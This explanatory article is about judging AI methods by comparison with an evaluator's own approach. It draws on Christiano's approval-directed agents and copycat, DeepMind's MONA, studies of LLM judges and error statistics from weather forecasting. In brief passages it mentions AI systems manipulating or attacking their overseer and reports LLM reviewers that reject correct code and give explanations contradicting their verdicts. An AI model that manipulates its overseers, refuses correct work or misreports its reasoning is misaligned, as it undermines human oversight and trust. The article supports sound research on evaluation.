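# Imitation-based evaluation: judging a method by what the evaluator would have done

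## What it means to judge a method by what you would have done

Imitation-based evaluation means judging a way of doing a task by comparing it with how the evaluator would have done it. People use it when nobody can check the result directly, because no answer key exists or because the consequences come too late or never come to light. The name is descriptive and isn't a standard term in any field. Most of the thinking behind it comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has written at length on how people could oversee AI systems, and from more recent work in which one AI system grades the output of another.

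The evaluator is the person or AI system that judges a method (Christiano uses the word "overseer"). The method may be a proposed way of doing the task or the system that uses it. The evaluator's own approach is what they would have done given the same task.

Suppose a town has to budget for repairs to its eleven road bridges. An AI system proposes a way of estimating the cost, and an engineer in the public works office must decide whether the town should rely on it. He can't wait to check the estimate against the final bills, because the council votes in the spring and the last bill will arrive in six or seven years. Even the bills would be an imperfect check, since a town that budgets too little puts some repairs off, and then nobody learns what those would have cost. The engineer can still draw on his own competence. He would walk each bridge, list the defects he can see, price each repair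 from a table of unit costs and add fifteen per cent for surprises. The AI's method instead collects the final bills from several hundred finished repairs in the region, picks out the bridges closest to the town's in age, length and material, and corrects for inflation.

If the engineer's total is $4.0 million and the AI's is $5.2 million, they disagree by $1.2 million. The town cares about the error of each estimate, which is its distance from the true cost, but nobody can observe that in time for the vote. A large disagreement shows that at least one of the estimates is well off, but not which one.

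### Three questions about one method

The engineer might use similarity scoring, which means rating the AI's method by how close it comes to his own approach. The method scores badly because it includes no site visit and no list of defects, and its total is thirty per cent above his.

He might instead ask whether the method is better than what he would do. This is error comparison, and it requires him to check his own record. On past jobs, contractors opened up a bridge deck, found corroded steel that no one could have seen from the road, and sent a final bill well above his estimate. The regional bills already include the cost of such surprises. He guesses that his own total will miss by about 35 per cent and the AI's by about 20, so he judges the AI's method to be better.

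He might instead use approval scoring, which means scoring the method by how good he expects it to be, whether or not he would have chosen it. The council wants to commit to a fixed sum with a 10 per cent reserve, and a method that tends to be off by 20 per cent is a poor basis for that, so he gives it three out of ten.

So the same method can be unlike the engineer's, better than his and still not good enough. These verdicts are consistent, but confusing one with another leads to bad decisions. If the town treats the low similarity score as a sign of low quality, it discards the better of its two estimates. If it assumes the method is good enough because its error is smaller than the engineer's, it commits to a budget it will probably exceed. The approval score can also mislead on its own, because the council may see "three out of ten", reject the method and fall back on the engineer's figure,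 which is worse.

A system can also score high on similarity but lose the error comparison, for example if it follows the engineer's routine step by step but takes unit costs from a ten-year-old table. Similarity scoring is still tempting because the evaluator needs to know only what he would have done. For an error comparison, he also needs some view of the errors he tends to make, and for an approval score, he needs a standard independent of both his approach and the system's.

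The engineer also can't safely compare the errors by scoring each approach separately and seeing which score is higher. *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* gives an example in which Alice and Bob value options separately and do badly, because they had each estimated the same quantity without realizing it. For the town, that quantity could be the price of steel. If the engineer imagines a volatile steel market while scoring the AI's method and a calm one while scoring his own, the gap between the scores reflects his inconsistent assumptions about steel. Comparing the two approaches directly removes that problem.

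### When the evaluator is a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM used to evaluate something. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use LLM judges to evaluate machine-written text. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that qualities like a text's creativity have no conventional metric.

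*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats for such a judge, which roughly match the engineer's three questions. In one, the judge scores a single response, say from 1 to 10, which is approval scoring. In another, the judge picks the better of two responses. This is the engineer's error comparison only if one of the two is what the judge itself would have written, and ordinarily both come from other systems. In the third, the judge rates the response against a reference answer, which the guide recommends for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. This is similarity scoring with somebody else's answer in place of the evaluator's own.

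*Judge's Verdict* (2025) scores an answer directly on its similarity to a reference. An LLM compares the two texts and awards 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial and 4 for exact. A separate prompt repeats the comparison with the texts in the other order, and the final score is the average of the two marks divided by four, so marks of 4 and 2 give 0.75. This score measures accuracy if the reference is right, but an answer that corrects a wrong reference loses marks.

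How well likeness indicates quality seems to depend on how many good answers a task has. In the experiments in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a reference answer helped judges on questions with a single answer. When they judged news summaries, having the source article helped, but adding a correct reference summary removed most of that benefit. A plausible explanation is that an article has many good summaries, so a summary can differ from the reference and still be good.

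Some judges produce their own reference answer. A judge prompt in *J-Zero* (2026) instructs the model to "work it out yourself and check" for mathematics, so the judge compares the answer with its own solution. For advice, the same prompt instructs the judge to assess usefulness and fit to the situation, without requiring it to come up with its own advice. The same evaluator may therefore use its own approach to judge one kind of task and a general standard to judge another.

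These verdicts matter more when developers train on them. A training signal is the number or label used to adjust a system during training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that score well, and the signal is a number called the reward. An evaluator whose scores serve as the reward is shaping the system's later behaviour as well as describing its present work, so it matters in practice which of the three questions the evaluator has answered.

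### Approval-directed agents

Imitation-based evaluation derives from an idea Christiano set out in 2014, in an essay now on the website Arbital under the title *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offers this as an alternative to goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks whatever it predicts will bring about some outcome. Hugh's rating depends on what he expects of an action, not on how it turns out.

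Most of the time, Hugh gives no rating. In the simplest version, Arthur asks how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to answer. *Human in counterfactual loop* ties the hypothetical to a real coin flip. The system consults a human if the coin lands heads, and it must predict the answer the human would give in that case.

Christiano acknowledges that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less capable. In chess, for example, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano responds that the imagined Hugh can be much more capable than the real one. The imagined Hugh can spend longer on each decision than any deadline allows, use assistants and powerful computers, and rate small internal steps, such as which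 lines a chess program explores, as well as the final move. Arthur can also help design a better overseer for his own successor. Christiano leaves open whether these measures are enough to overcome the limit, but calls himself cautiously optimistic.

The essay also shows how approval can become close to imitation. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. If Arthur can predict Hugh perfectly, he does what Hugh would tell him to do, but if he can't, the all-or-nothing scale is dangerous. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Driving across is 99 per cent likely to be the action that earns the 1, so Arthur drives. Hugh should have scored a fatal crossing far below a needless detour, or given high scores only to crossings that Arthur knew to be safe. A useful approval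 score has to show how much better or worse each action is, and a record of only what the overseer would have picked leaves that out.

Christiano concedes in *In defense of maximization* that approval is a proxy for the good consequences people want, and that the action with the highest approval might be one the overseer has misunderstood. He worries about this less than he otherwise would because the overseer approves of actions rather than outcomes, which he thinks leaves a narrower set of problems, such as deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer.

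In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a version of the idea into a training method, and they say Christiano's essay had a similar target. The reward for each step combines any immediate reward from the task with the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, and it doesn't depend on later outcomes. They distinguish two ways to make this forecast, which the word "approval" tends to blur. The overseer can imagine finishing the task himself and approve a step if it would help him finish, or he can assume the AI will continue, without knowing exactly how, and estimate how useful the step is in that case.

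In the town's case, suppose the AI's first step is to request the regional bills. Under the stricter version, the engineer gives credit only if he could finish an estimate from those bills, while under the looser one he only has to see why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues consider the stricter version one of the safest options but probably too conservative, because it requires an overseer who can complete the whole plan, and evaluating a plan is usually easier than making and executing one. Their main experiments used the looser version. Under both versions, an overseer will undervalue a good step if he can't see in advance why it is good. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. It baffled top players, who thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant.

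### The copycat

The "copycat" takes similarity scoring to its limit, as approval-directed agents do with approval scoring. Christiano describes it in *Against mimicry* as a system that predicts what its user would do in a given situation and then does the same. Its appeal is the easily understood guarantee that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) pointed out that much of machine learning already worked this way, with object recognition systems copying human labellers and translation systems copying human translators.

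He thinks several initial objections fail. One is that no human is ever in the AI's situation. He replies that a user can operate the system by remote control, so that the human's outputs have the same format as the AI's. Another is that the human may be bad at the task, to which he replies that the copycat can imitate a human who has AI help. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* makes the same point using an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which directly imitates an expert. The algorithm can never outperform the expert and reproduces every quirk that it can measure in linear terms, but an expert with good tools may perform far above the ordinary human level.

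Christiano thinks the copycat is flawed because a machine usually can't match a person exactly, and the closest available match may be a bad one. In his example, a block-stacking robot copies its teacher best by copying his failures. In *Imitation and justification*, he adds that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, however, he considers approval suited to weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suited to very powerful ones, which can reproduce human behaviour successfully. He notes that real systems may be strong enough to manipulate a person but still unable to imitate one.

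The copycat's guarantee also covers less than it may seem to. A copycat of the town's engineer would never propose an estimate he would find bizarre, but it would miss the corroded steel whenever he would.

### Earlier forms of the error comparison

Neither proposal addresses which of two approaches is more likely to be wrong. Philosophers took up that question earlier and separately, in the debate over what to do when someone as competent as you reaches a different answer. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a share and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen argues that each should now consider the two figures about equally likely to be correct.

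Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) states the comparison as a general rule. When you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the matter through, to your being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. To defend the rule, Elga imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you were 70 per cent confident in your own judgment in every dispute, you would end up sure that you were the better judge, only because your friend kept disagreeing with you. Elga calls this absurd. Outside information can justify favouring one side, as when you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot. In the engineer's case, the $1.2 million gap is no evidence against the AI's method, and what he knows about hidden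 corrosion gives him reason to doubt his own.

Pruss (2018) makes the related point that someone in a disagreement should reason from a model of where the errors come from instead of just moving towards the other person's view.

Machine learning has a formal rule for this comparison. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) studies a classifier that can either answer or pass a case to a human expert, as a hospital might do with chest X-rays. It proves that the classifier and expert together make the fewest mistakes if the classifier hands over a case whenever its own expected error on that case is higher than the expert's. Because the rule applies case by case, a classifier that is worse overall may still be the better choice for some cases. The engineer could likewise prefer the AI's figure for the steel bridges, where corrosion is hard to see,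 and his own for a stone bridge with no close match in the regional records. Mozannar and Sontag's system learns when to hand over from examples labelled with the correct answer. The engineer has no such examples for his eleven bridges, so he has to estimate both errors some other way.

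## How to carry out the comparison

There is no standard procedure for comparing two approaches by judgment, but Christiano's writings and recent experiments on LLM judges support the following order. The engineer first fixes the question and what counts as an error. He makes his own estimate before looking at the AI's, and writes down his reasons and his confidence. He then finds the first step where the two approaches differ, lists what could be wrong with each approach there, and decides between them. Finally, he records the verdict so that someone can check it against the bills when they arrive.

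### Fixing the question

"Which estimate is better?" is too vague to answer without knowing which errors matter to the town. It might care about any distance from the final cost, or mostly about shortfalls, because a half-repaired bridge stays closed while a surplus goes back into the general fund. If only shortfalls matter, the higher estimate has an advantage whatever method produced it. The engineer should decide which errors count before he sees any numbers, since afterwards he could easily drift towards the definition that favours his own estimate. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends the same order for testing LLM applications: teams should first define acceptable output and decide which failures are most serious.

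A written definition can make a large difference to an LLM judge. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, found that a judge's grades had a correlation of 0.20 with those of human experts without a rubric (a written list of what to mark) and 0.63 with one. Human graders who used the rubric agreed closely with the lead expert (0.97). Their remaining disagreements were rarely about the numbers and mostly about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain. The engineer's definition should therefore also specify whether the town wants only an accurate total or also one that an auditor can trace.

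### Making one's own attempt first

The engineer could read the AI's estimate first and then ask himself what he would have done. That saves work, because he can go straight to the parts that look doubtful. But the AI's figure may then influence his own, so he learns little if the two agree.

LLM judges have the same problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when they asked it separately, but misjudged other models' answers to that problem. They also had it judge two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when they asked it to reason step by step, and to 3 when they gave it a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the benchmark's reference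 answers, so a separate attempt by the same model seems to have prevented most of the failures. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but the result suggests that a judge can have the right knowledge and fail to use it after seeing a wrong answer.

Even a bare number can influence a judge. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The group that saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in eight LLMs, which scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also presented the text as a revision and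 gave a supposed earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks on average when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's marks hardly changed. Because the prompt also included an attempt number, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the score itself. The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1 with one of the texts, and neither reduced the drop. Its marks fell by 0.43 with no remedy, 0.46 with an explicit warning to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion in turn. The direct safeguard is to keep the earlier score out of the prompt. Likewise, the engineer can keep the AI's report closed until he has his own total.

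An evaluator who attempts the task first may get it wrong and then judge a correct answer against their own mistaken one. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven LLMs answer questions and then use their own answers as references when judging other models. On MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, this worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly themselves.

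In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the cases in which the judge could answer the question correctly from those in which it couldn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues had built. Human experts marked 1,200 LLM responses, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five LLMs then had to pick the correct response from pairs containing one right and one wrong. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The results for two of the judges are given below as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

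| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

A judge's own answer helped as a reference only when it was correct, and correctness mattered more than who wrote the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

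More recent judges may gain less from a reference. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language teaching, tried three prompts on 48 tasks with judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. The prompt with an expert's reference answer matched human markers at least as well as the plain prompt. The prompt that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning matched them less well than either.

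Nobody can give the engineer a verified answer for his bridges, so he has to rely on his own attempt and weigh it by how likely it is to be right. If estimating all eleven bridges would take too long, he can do three of them properly before he opens the AI's report.

### Writing down reasons and confidence

The engineer should record how he reached his total, how sure he is of it and which parts he trusts least. He might write that he is confident about the stone bridge and doubtful about three steel ones. He should do this before he sees the other figure, because Elga's rule for disagreements uses the probability he would have given before he thought the dispute through, and he can't reliably reconstruct that afterwards. He will also need his reasoning in the next step, because a total of $4.0 million on its own can only be compared with another total.

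### Finding where the two approaches part

Comparing the answers is quickest. It shows how large the gap is but not what caused it, and two approaches can reach the same total through different mistakes that happen to cancel out. Comparing steps can reveal the cause, but only if the approaches share steps, and the AI's method never lists defects. The engineer could also compare the methods as wholes, by the kinds of mistakes each tends to make. This works even when he can't see the steps, but it ignores anything peculiar to these eleven bridges.

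He can combine all three. Suppose he breaks down the $1.2 million gap by bridge and finds that $900,000 comes from the three steel bridges. For one of them, he priced the repairs at $400,000 and added his usual 15 per cent for surprises, for a total of $460,000. The AI's figure, based on comparable jobs, is $800,000. The methods differ before the question of whether 15 per cent is enough, because he started from the damage he could see, while the AI's method started from what contractors ended up repairing. His starting point affects the rest of his calculation, including the allowance, which is a percentage of the cost of repairing the visible damage.

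It can be much easier to notice that something is wrong than to find the faulty step. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five LLMs review short programs, half of which contained known bugs. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation almost always described the symptom, such as a wrong output, accurately, but it identified the kind of bug in only 58 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the set of programs. Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to grade these explanations, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

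### Listing what could be wrong on each side

An evaluator who looks for faults only in the other approach will probably report some even when there are none. Jin and Chen's main experiment shows how strong this tendency can be. For each of more than 700 programming tasks, they paired a correct program with a buggy one. The reviewers saw the requirement and the code but couldn't run any tests. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

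On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 36 per cent of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 74 per cent when it also had to explain its answer, and 88 per cent when it had to offer a fix as well. Requiring an explanation also reduced the share of buggy programs it accepted from 3.7 per cent to none. The effect on correct programs varied between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate rose only from 35 per cent with the yes-or-no prompt to 40 per cent when it had to give both an explanation and a fix. Mistral Small's fell from 61 to 48 per cent when it had to explain, then rose to 74 per cent when it also had to offer a fix.

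Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half cited a supposed logic error, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14 per cent were based on a requirement that nobody had set.

The engineer can guard against this by listing the faults of both approaches and giving a concrete case for each. He can cite past jobs where contractors found corroded steel under the deck as evidence against his own approach. He might object to the AI's approach because he suspects that some of the regional bills include widening work his town doesn't need, and he can check the bills for the steel bridges to find out. If he can't find a case for an objection, he should mark it as a guess.

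Code can be checked more decisively by running it. A reviewer that proposes a fix has written its own version of the program, so Jin and Chen ran both the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and gave the same outputs, or if only the original passed, they overturned the rejection. If only the fix passed, they kept the rejection. If both failed, they went back to the benchmark's own tests and let the reviewer try again, up to twice. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections on MBPP fell from 69 to 29 per cent, although slightly more programs with bugs got through. The engineer's closest equivalent is to try both approaches on an old repair whose final bill he has.

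### Scoring separately or comparing directly

The engineer could score each approach separately or ask directly which is better. Christiano argues for direct comparison in Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*. He defines a function C(a, a′) that takes two options and returns a number from −1 to 1. A positive number means that a is better, a negative one means that a′ is better, and the size shows by how much. Swapping the options reverses the sign, so C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). He finds this much easier than giving each option a rating V(a) between 0 and 1, because he often has no absolute sense of how good an option is. To separate similar options, ratings would also have to be both sensitive to small differences and extremely consistent with one another, which is hard to achieve.

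Christiano uses a cup of coffee to show the problem with separate ratings. To judge how drinking it would affect Alice's life, an overseer estimates how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtracts. Suppose the coffee changes her happiness by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and each estimate is typically off by 5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by about 7 points, seventy times the actual effect.

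If each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is 0 for independent estimates. When the overseer considers both options together, he uses the same guesses about Alice's job and health for each, which pushes ρ towards 1, so those errors mostly cancel. Christiano presents this as a hope about how people make comparisons, and it depends on how much the options have in common. The engineer's guess about the price of steel affects both estimates and largely cancels, but his blindness to hidden corrosion affects only his own and doesn't cancel, so he has to judge it directly.

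Human raters also tend to agree more often when they choose between two responses than when they give absolute scores, which Commey attributes to the simpler task. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, so 10 options make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. LLM judges can also favour an answer because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its two verdicts matched only 65 per cent of the time. They therefore ran each comparison both ways and called it a tie if the verdicts conflicted, which enforces the sign reversal that C requires. A comparison also can't show whether the winner is good enough, so the engineer still needs a separate judgment about the council's 10 per cent reserve.

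Comparisons can also form a cycle, so that whichever option the evaluator picks, he prefers another. Suppose a consultant offers the town a third estimate. The engineer prefers the AI's estimate to his own because of the hidden corrosion, and his own to the consultant's because he has walked the bridges. But he prefers the consultant's to the AI's because the consultant can explain every line to the council.

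Christiano's solution is to treat C as the payoff in a game. Two players propose options a and a′, and one receives C(a, a′) while the other receives −C(a, a′). At the game's minimax equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy, and the strategy may be a random mix of options. If the engineer's three preferences are equally strong, the players choose each estimate a third of the time. For any option x in the mix and any rival y, x does better than y against some option z, so no rival is reliably better. Christiano thinks this is good enough for most of his intended uses, even if C records only which option is better and not by how much.

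The town needs one budget, so choosing among three estimates by lottery is little help. The circle is more useful to the engineer as a warning that he changed his standard partway through, since he compared two of the pairs on accuracy and the third on ease of explanation. If he returns to the definition of error he fixed at the start, the circle may disappear.

### Recording the verdict

The last bill won't arrive for six or seven years, and by then the engineer may not remember what he thought. His record should include the definition of error, both totals, his confidence, the step where the two approaches diverged, and the reason for his decision. It should also include what would prove him wrong, for example if the final bills for the steel bridges are close to his own figures.

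The evaluator should also check that his reasons support his verdict, because an LLM judge's reasons sometimes don't. Jin and Chen found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93 per cent of them, it rejected a program that its explanation described as fine.

A later reviewer should make a fresh judgment before reading the original decision. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which human reviewers had labelled. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 per cent of those errors when it didn't see the old label and 11 per cent when it did. When the researchers showed it false labels for the other 219, its accuracy on them fell from 76 to 68 per cent. A warning to ignore the label prevented that loss, although the same kind of warning had failed with numerical scores.

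### Comparing AI with professionals' own work

Two benchmarks make this comparison on a large scale, using a professional's finished work instead of the evaluator's own attempt. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. For each task, experts from the same occupation compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Because the graders judge other people's work, they have less reason than the engineer to favour one side. At release, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

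The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort.

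Both benchmarks compare finished work, so their scores don't show where an AI's approach differed from the professional's. Graders can also miss a flaw that becomes apparent only years later, such as a bridge estimate that was too low. And each score is an average over many pieces of work, so a client with one project still has to judge whether it is the kind that the AI does well.

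## How to estimate which approach has the smaller error

Comparing two approaches step by step can show the engineer why they differ on one job, but he needs figures from many jobs to judge which usually comes closer to the true cost. Suppose he moves to the national roads agency, where he and the AI each estimate the cost of dozens of repair programmes a year, most of them around $40 million. The final bills are years away, so he can observe only the disagreements between the two estimates. A short equation relates those disagreements to the errors in each estimate.

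### From disagreement to error

Let t be the true cost of a programme. The engineer's estimate is t + e, where e is his error, and the AI's is t + m, where m is the error of its method. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes t and leaves m − e. The square of that is m² + e² − 2me, and averaging over many programmes gives:

*expected squared disagreement = method's mean squared error + evaluator's mean squared error − 2 × expected product of their errors*

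Squaring the errors keeps overestimates from cancelling underestimates. The square root of a mean squared error is back in dollars and gives a typical error. The expected product of the two errors measures the error that the engineer and the method share. It is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction on the same programmes, and zero if their errors are unrelated and at least one of them is right on average. Dividing it by the product of the two typical errors gives a correlation between −1 and 1. Atmospheric scientists use the same equation to compare weather instruments, for example in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets* (Rieckh and Anthes, 2018).

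The equation doesn't change if the engineer and the method swap places, so a typical disagreement of $5 million fits an engineer who is typically off by $4 million and a method that is typically off by $3 million, or the reverse, equally well. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, a guide to comparing wind measurements, note that people often avoid this problem by assuming their reference is perfect and attributing every difference to the system they are testing.

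That assumption would have led to the wrong verdict on GraphCast, an AI weather model. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and Antonio (2026) compared its six-hour forecasts with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that researchers widely treat as the truth. The two disagreed over Ethiopia, and the error was in ERA5, which was spuriously warm there at 6 a.m. universal time on about 7 per cent of dates. The researchers couldn't have told which was wrong from the size of the disagreement. They identified the error by tracing how ERA5 had combined temperature reports from one time with a background forecast for another.

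Suppose the engineer knows his own typical error, perhaps from old jobs. The method's typical error is then at least the difference between that figure and the typical disagreement, and at most their sum. If his error is $4 million and the disagreement is $5 million, the method's error is between $1 million and $9 million. If the disagreement is more than twice his own error, the method is worse than he is. But agreement alone can't prove that the method is better, because the upper limit is never below his own error. To conclude that, he also has to know something about shared error. If there is none, he can subtract the square of his error from the square of the disagreement (25 − 16 = 9) and take the square root, which puts the method's typical error at $3 million.

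These results concern averages, and we can learn much less from a single job. In the town example, the engineer guessed that his estimate would miss by about 35 per cent and the AI's by about 20. If the true cost is near $5 million and the errors are unrelated, the typical gap between the two estimates is about $2 million. The actual gap was $1.2 million. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a gap of that size or smaller occurs about 45 per cent of the time, so we can conclude very little from it.

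### A poor evaluator can rank methods correctly

When the engineer compares two methods, his own mean squared error is part of both methods' mean squared disagreement with him, so it cancels when he subtracts one disagreement from the other. This leaves the true difference between the methods' mean squared errors, minus twice the difference between the expected products of each method's error and his. If those expected products are equal, the method with the smaller mean squared error will also be closer to him on average, however large his own errors are.

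For example, suppose an evaluator is typically off by $10 million, two methods are typically off by $3 million and $5 million, and all the errors are unrelated. The methods' expected squared disagreements with the evaluator are 100 + 9 = 109 and 100 + 25 = 125. The more accurate method has the smaller disagreement, and the difference of 16 equals the difference between the two methods' squared errors. But the evaluator's large error adds noise, so he needs many more programmes to distinguish that difference from chance.

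Economists rely on this when they forecast volatility, which is how much an asset's price fluctuates. They can't observe volatility directly, so they score forecasts against rough stand-ins such as the square of the day's return. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, showed that a stand-in can distort the comparison even when it is right on average. He worked out which measures of distance preserve the correct ranking, and found that squared distance does but absolute distance may not.

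For example, suppose a programme costs $40 million, and the engineer would estimate $38 million four times in five and $48 million the fifth time, so he is right on average. One method always gives the true cost of $40 million, and another always gives $38 million. The correct method differs from the engineer's estimate by $3.2 million on average, while the other differs by only $2 million because it matches his most common answer. Averaging the squared gaps ranks the methods correctly, with 16 for the correct method and 20 for the other. An engineer who averages the plain dollar gaps can therefore pick the wrong method even without any shared error.

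### Shared error can reverse the ranking

Now suppose the engineer's typical error is $4 million, and he is comparing two methods. Method A is typically off by $3 million, and its errors are unrelated to his. Method B is typically off by $5 million, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with his.

- For A, the expected squared disagreement is 9 + 16 − 0 = 25, so the typical gap is $5 million.
- For B, it is 25 + 16 − 2 × 0.8 × 5 × 4 = 9, so the typical gap is $3 million.

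B is worse than both A and the engineer, but it looks more like the engineer than A does. An evaluator who scores by similarity would therefore select B, and would also select the system that copies the engineer's routine with an old price table.

If he assumed that B's errors were unrelated to his and subtracted 16 from 9, he would get −7. A mean squared error can't be negative, so he would notice the shared error. With a weaker correlation, he could miss it. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, B's squared disagreement is 21 and the subtraction leaves 5, so he would estimate B's typical error at about $2.2 million when it is $5 million.

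The engineer can rank two methods wrongly even if their errors have the same correlation with his, because the expected product of his error and a method's error also depends on how large the method's errors are. Suppose both correlations are 0.8, his estimates are typically off by $4 million, and the two methods are typically off by $1 million and $3 million. Their mean squared disagreements with him are 10.6 and 5.8, so the worse method again looks closer to him.

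Weather centres have run into this problem. They often score a forecast against their own "analysis", their best estimate of the atmosphere at the time the forecast was for. They make the analysis by correcting a short forecast from the same model with observations, so it keeps some of that forecast's errors. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020) describe the extreme case in *"Twin-analysis" verification*. A centre that used no observations would have an analysis identical to its forecast, and the forecast would get a perfect score. Conversely, adding observations in a region that had few can improve the analysis but make the forecasts score worse.

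To measure the effect at Japan's weather service, Hotta and colleagues made a "twin" analysis with the same model and observations but a separate starting point, then scored the same forecasts against both analyses. The forecasts looked significantly worse against the twin for up to about two days ahead, and for some quantities the difference lasted three days or more. For one standard 24-hour measure, the difference was as large as the effect of adding or removing a type of satellite instrument. The twin reveals only errors that come from a shared starting point. Both analyses use the same model, so they share its biases, which Hotta and colleagues consider very difficult to deal with. Similarly, running an LLM judge twice can reveal random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

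A related concern is that developers train many AI weather models on ERA5 and researchers then score them against it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) checked for unfairness by repeating part of the comparison with the European weather centre's operational analysis as the reference, and got broadly consistent results. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of record-breaking weather, also used both references. This check is useful, but it can't expose errors that both references share, such as the false warmth over Ethiopia.

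### Yes-or-no judgments

The engineer may also have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge deck needs replacing. The equation then applies to rates, so the rate of disagreement equals the method's error rate plus the evaluator's error rate, minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so these cases don't count as disagreements.

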